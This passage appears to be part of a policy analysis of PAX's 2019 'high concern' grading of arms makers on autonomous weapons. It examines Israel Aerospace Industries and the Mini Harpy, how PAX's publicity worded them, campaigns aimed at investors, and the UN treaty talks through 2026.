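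In its press release, PAX wrote that the Mini Harpy "from Israel" can "independently detect, attack and destroy enemy targets". PAX dropped IAI's name and the quotation marks, so the company's sales pitch read as PAX's own statement of fact. PAX also added the word "independently", which IAI had not used in either of the statements Slijper quoted, and left out Slijper's warning that he drew no conclusions about how autonomous the listed weapons were.

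The stronger wording is defensible as a claim about what the weapon can do. PAX wrote only that the weapon "can" attack independently, and IAI now sells it with an optional autonomous mode.

The sentence is misleading as a description of the Mini Harpy, though, because someone who read only the press release would not learn that the weapon had an operator. Briefly mentioning that the operator could stop an attack would have fixed this. PAX also had less evidence for the sentence in 2019 than there is today. The closest support in the report was Slijper's remark that the Mini Harpy combined the capabilities of the Harpy and the Harop.

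### A more careful opinion article

PAX's Maaike Beenes described the weapons more cautiously that same week in *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines*, an article for the news agency IPS (Beenes, 2019). She cited the total of 30 high-concern companies and named ten, including IAI, but did not mention the Mini Harpy. The article opened with the examples of the Warmate 2, a Polish loitering munition, and the Dual-Mode Brimstone missile. Beenes wrote that "right now these weapons are under human control", but warned that the technology was designed to keep people out.

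That is a generous description of the Brimstone, which has no human-in-the-loop mode after launch. If choosing the area and the target type is enough to put a Brimstone under human control, it should be enough for a Harpy too. PAX had not settled what counts as meaningful human control, so within a few days it could describe one weapon that finds its own targets as under human control and another as independent.

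Slijper's summary lists ten companies, including IAI, and immediately afterwards explains the grade in a sentence about companies working on the "most relevant" technologies without clear policies. Beenes also moved this sentence so that it applied to all 30 companies. This makes no difference to IAI, but it is harsher on the 20 not on Slijper's list.

### Where IAI's name appeared

Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, reprinted the opening of PAX's press release under the headline *The era of killer robots is upon us*. The excerpt included the claim about the Mini Harpy but not IAI's name or the total of 30. Statewatch credited the headline to PAX, but weeks later PAX told Norway's fund advisers that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

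The defence press also covered the survey. Defense Daily's *Companies Developing Lethal Autonomous Weapons, As Groups Seek Ban* opened by saying that "dozens" of defence companies were developing such weapons, according to a recent report. The opening did not name IAI, and the picture above it showed the Kargu, a Turkish loitering munition.

Slijper had not found this. A "high concern" grade did not mean that a company was making a lethal autonomous weapon. PAX was partly to blame for the confusion because it had written in its press release that killer robots "are being developed" and that the number of companies developing autonomous weapons had risen sharply. Defense Daily did add that technology specialists disagreed about how close such weapons were to being ready.

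In Germany, the antimilitarist group Informationsstelle Militarisierung cited the report on 13 November. The passage it quotes in *Autonome Systeme* (2019) is about the industry in general and does not mention IAI.

Two republications kept IAI's name. The website Global Issues carried IPS's *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines* in full, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots posted the complete PAX report on its site, including IAI's grade and refusal to take part. The campaign returned to the Mini Harpy with an entry in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), but that report is arranged by weapon, so a company's grade has no obvious place in it.

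The publicity was thus poorly suited to embarrassing IAI in particular, if that was what PAX wanted. The press release and the Statewatch reprint mentioned the weapon but did not name IAI, while the opinion article and its repost named the company and left out the weapon. A reader generally had to open the report to link the two.

### Pressing companies and governments

PAX wanted arms producers to commit publicly not to work on lethal autonomous weapons, adopt a clear policy saying so, and let employees discuss their concerns openly. In the press release, it added that the policy should make meaningful human control "an integral part of the design and development" of weapons. This was more demanding than the survey's question about policy, which IAI could have answered with a general sentence about a human in the loop. A design rule would affect which modes IAI's engineers build into a Mini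 Harpy.

A bad grade was unlikely to put much pressure on IAI. The company sells its weapons to armed forces, some of which want the autonomy that PAX objects to, and it has no consumer brand to protect. A technology company that depends on the goodwill of the public and of software engineers has more to lose from a similar grade.

IAI's silence was nearly as useful to the campaign for a treaty as an answer would have been. Slijper cited the ten companies without clear policies and concluded directly that it was "more urgent than ever" for states to act. Beenes wrote almost entirely for governments, calling new international law the most effective way to prevent the weapons and blaming a handful of countries for stalling the debate. Used this way, the grades are meant to show that producers will not restrain themselves. They are decent evidence that many producers had not promised to, although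 some of the silent companies may never have received the questions.

### Pressing investors

PAX did not mention the grades or IAI in its submission of 4 December 2019 on the ethical guidelines of Norway's Government Pension Fund Global. The submission was an early chance to use the grades with a large investor whose decisions other funds watch. PAX cited *Slippery Slope* only once, in a footnote to the statement that arms companies will eventually be the ones to weaponise AI.

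The document named no companies under lethal autonomous weapons, although PAX had published a list of 30 high-concern companies less than a month before. It did name 11 companies that the fund should consider excluding for work on nuclear weapons, and four for supplying countries involved in the war in Yemen. The most likely reason it named none for autonomous weapons is that the fund excludes companies for what they make, and PAX's position was that nobody yet made them.

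PAX instead asked that the fund add lethal autonomous weapons to its list of excluded products and use meaningful human control as a test for other weapons. It also wanted the exclusion to cover "the broader category" of weapons that select and engage targets without a human in the loop. The Harpy, as IAI advertises it, seems to belong in that category, so adopting PAX's wording would have given the fund grounds to exclude IAI.

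One of the 11 companies on the nuclear list was Leonardo, which PAX had just graded "best practice" on autonomous weapons. The two assessments are consistent, because Slijper had explained under his table that the grades did not cover other controversial weapons or exports. An investor therefore could not use even the best grade as a general approval of a company.

The Israeli government owned all of IAI, so pension funds had no shares to sell and no vote at a general meeting. The only shareholder campaigners could press was the government, which PAX was already trying to reach through the treaty talks.

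State ownership does not always keep private investors out, however. PAX's later report on the arms trade, *Invested in War* (Gerritse, Slijper and Muñoz, April 2026), found that large European pension funds and insurers held about €35 million in shares and bonds of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, which is also state-owned. According to the report, investors who own either shares or bonds have a responsibility to use their influence. The same reasoning would apply to anyone who bought IAI's bonds, although bondholders have no vote and can exert pressure mainly by refusing to lend again.

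IAI's chairman expects a share offering within a year, which would give campaigners a more direct way to influence the company. Funds could ask for a policy on human control as a condition of buying shares, but they could not force IAI to adopt one if the government kept a controlling stake.

### PAX's reports in 2026

A grade for IAI might have been useful in an investor campaign like *Invested in War*, but that report is about arms sales rather than autonomous weapons. Gerritse and colleagues examined sales to 52 states where they saw a high risk that buyers would use the weapons in serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. They then traced which of ten large European investors held shares or bonds in 14 selected sellers, which do not include IAI.

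Twelve of the 14 companies had been in the 2019 survey, but they were not chosen by grade. The selection started from SIPRI's ranking of arms companies and left out those for which the research found no controversial sales or no financial links. It also put three European companies ahead of some larger ones from elsewhere, because the report was about European finance. IAI's absence is therefore no sign that PAX had become less worried about it. Israel appears in the report mainly as a buyer, and six of the selected companies had supplied it with arms.

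PAX's view of companies' silence had changed little since 2019. It wrote to all 14 companies and received replies from Airbus, Thales and Rheinmetall. PAX wrote that the silence of several companies, including Boeing and General Dynamics, "should serve as a red flag" for investors. This was a better use of non-response than the 2019 grade, because it treated silence as evidence about a company's willingness to talk, not about how its weapons work.

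According to the report, several companies had also improved their human rights policies since PAX's earlier studies of the arms trade. It named Airbus, General Dynamics, Leonardo, RTX and Saab as companies whose policies now mention the risks of arms sales. All of them had nevertheless continued to supply countries on the list. A policy on autonomy could have equally little effect on a company's products.

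PAX returned to the subject of autonomy in June 2026 with *When algorithms go to war*, which it wrote with Privacy International. PAX's summary of the report focused on large American technology companies, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and on the newer military suppliers Anduril and Palantir. The summary mentioned Elbit as a partner of Nvidia, but did not mention IAI or repeat the 2019 grades.

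PAX again addressed states, investors and companies, with a separate list of demands for each. It called on states to start negotiating a treaty without delay, and on investors to require the companies they finance to stay out of weapons without meaningful human control. Its demand on companies was stronger than in 2019, when it had asked them to promise not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. It now told them to "stop developing or selling" weapons that operate without meaningful human control. That wording suggests that PAX no longer regarded such weapons as only a future danger, but PAX did not say whether any of IAI's products were among them.

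### IAI and the treaty talks since 2019

IAI had told PAX that it would not take part "at this point", which left room for a later answer. In both its submission to Norway and its 2026 summary, PAX neither mentioned a later answer nor credited the survey with any change at the company.

The grade has had no visible effect on how IAI sells the weapons that worried PAX. If anything, the company now advertises more autonomy for the Mini Harpy than it did in 2019. Levy's statement in 2026 that a dedicated body manages the risks of AI comes closest to answering PAX's concern. But such a body could manage those risks without limiting which targets a weapon may select for itself, and Levy may have had different risks in mind.

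*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reported that Israel, which owns IAI, was one of a few states, with China, Russia and the United States, that insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion. Most states wanted to delete it, and some warned that it could create a loophole for weapons that damage objects. IAI's Harpy attacks radars, so the company could try to use that loophole. Israel gave initial support to a compromise clarifying that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded.

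Israel also had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states accepted. According to Bruun and colleagues, states with reservations asked whether the phrase would require such control during design as well as deployment and use. A requirement at the design stage would apply directly to companies like IAI, and is close to what PAX had asked arms producers to accept voluntarily in 2019.

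The latest round of talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The CCW's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations.
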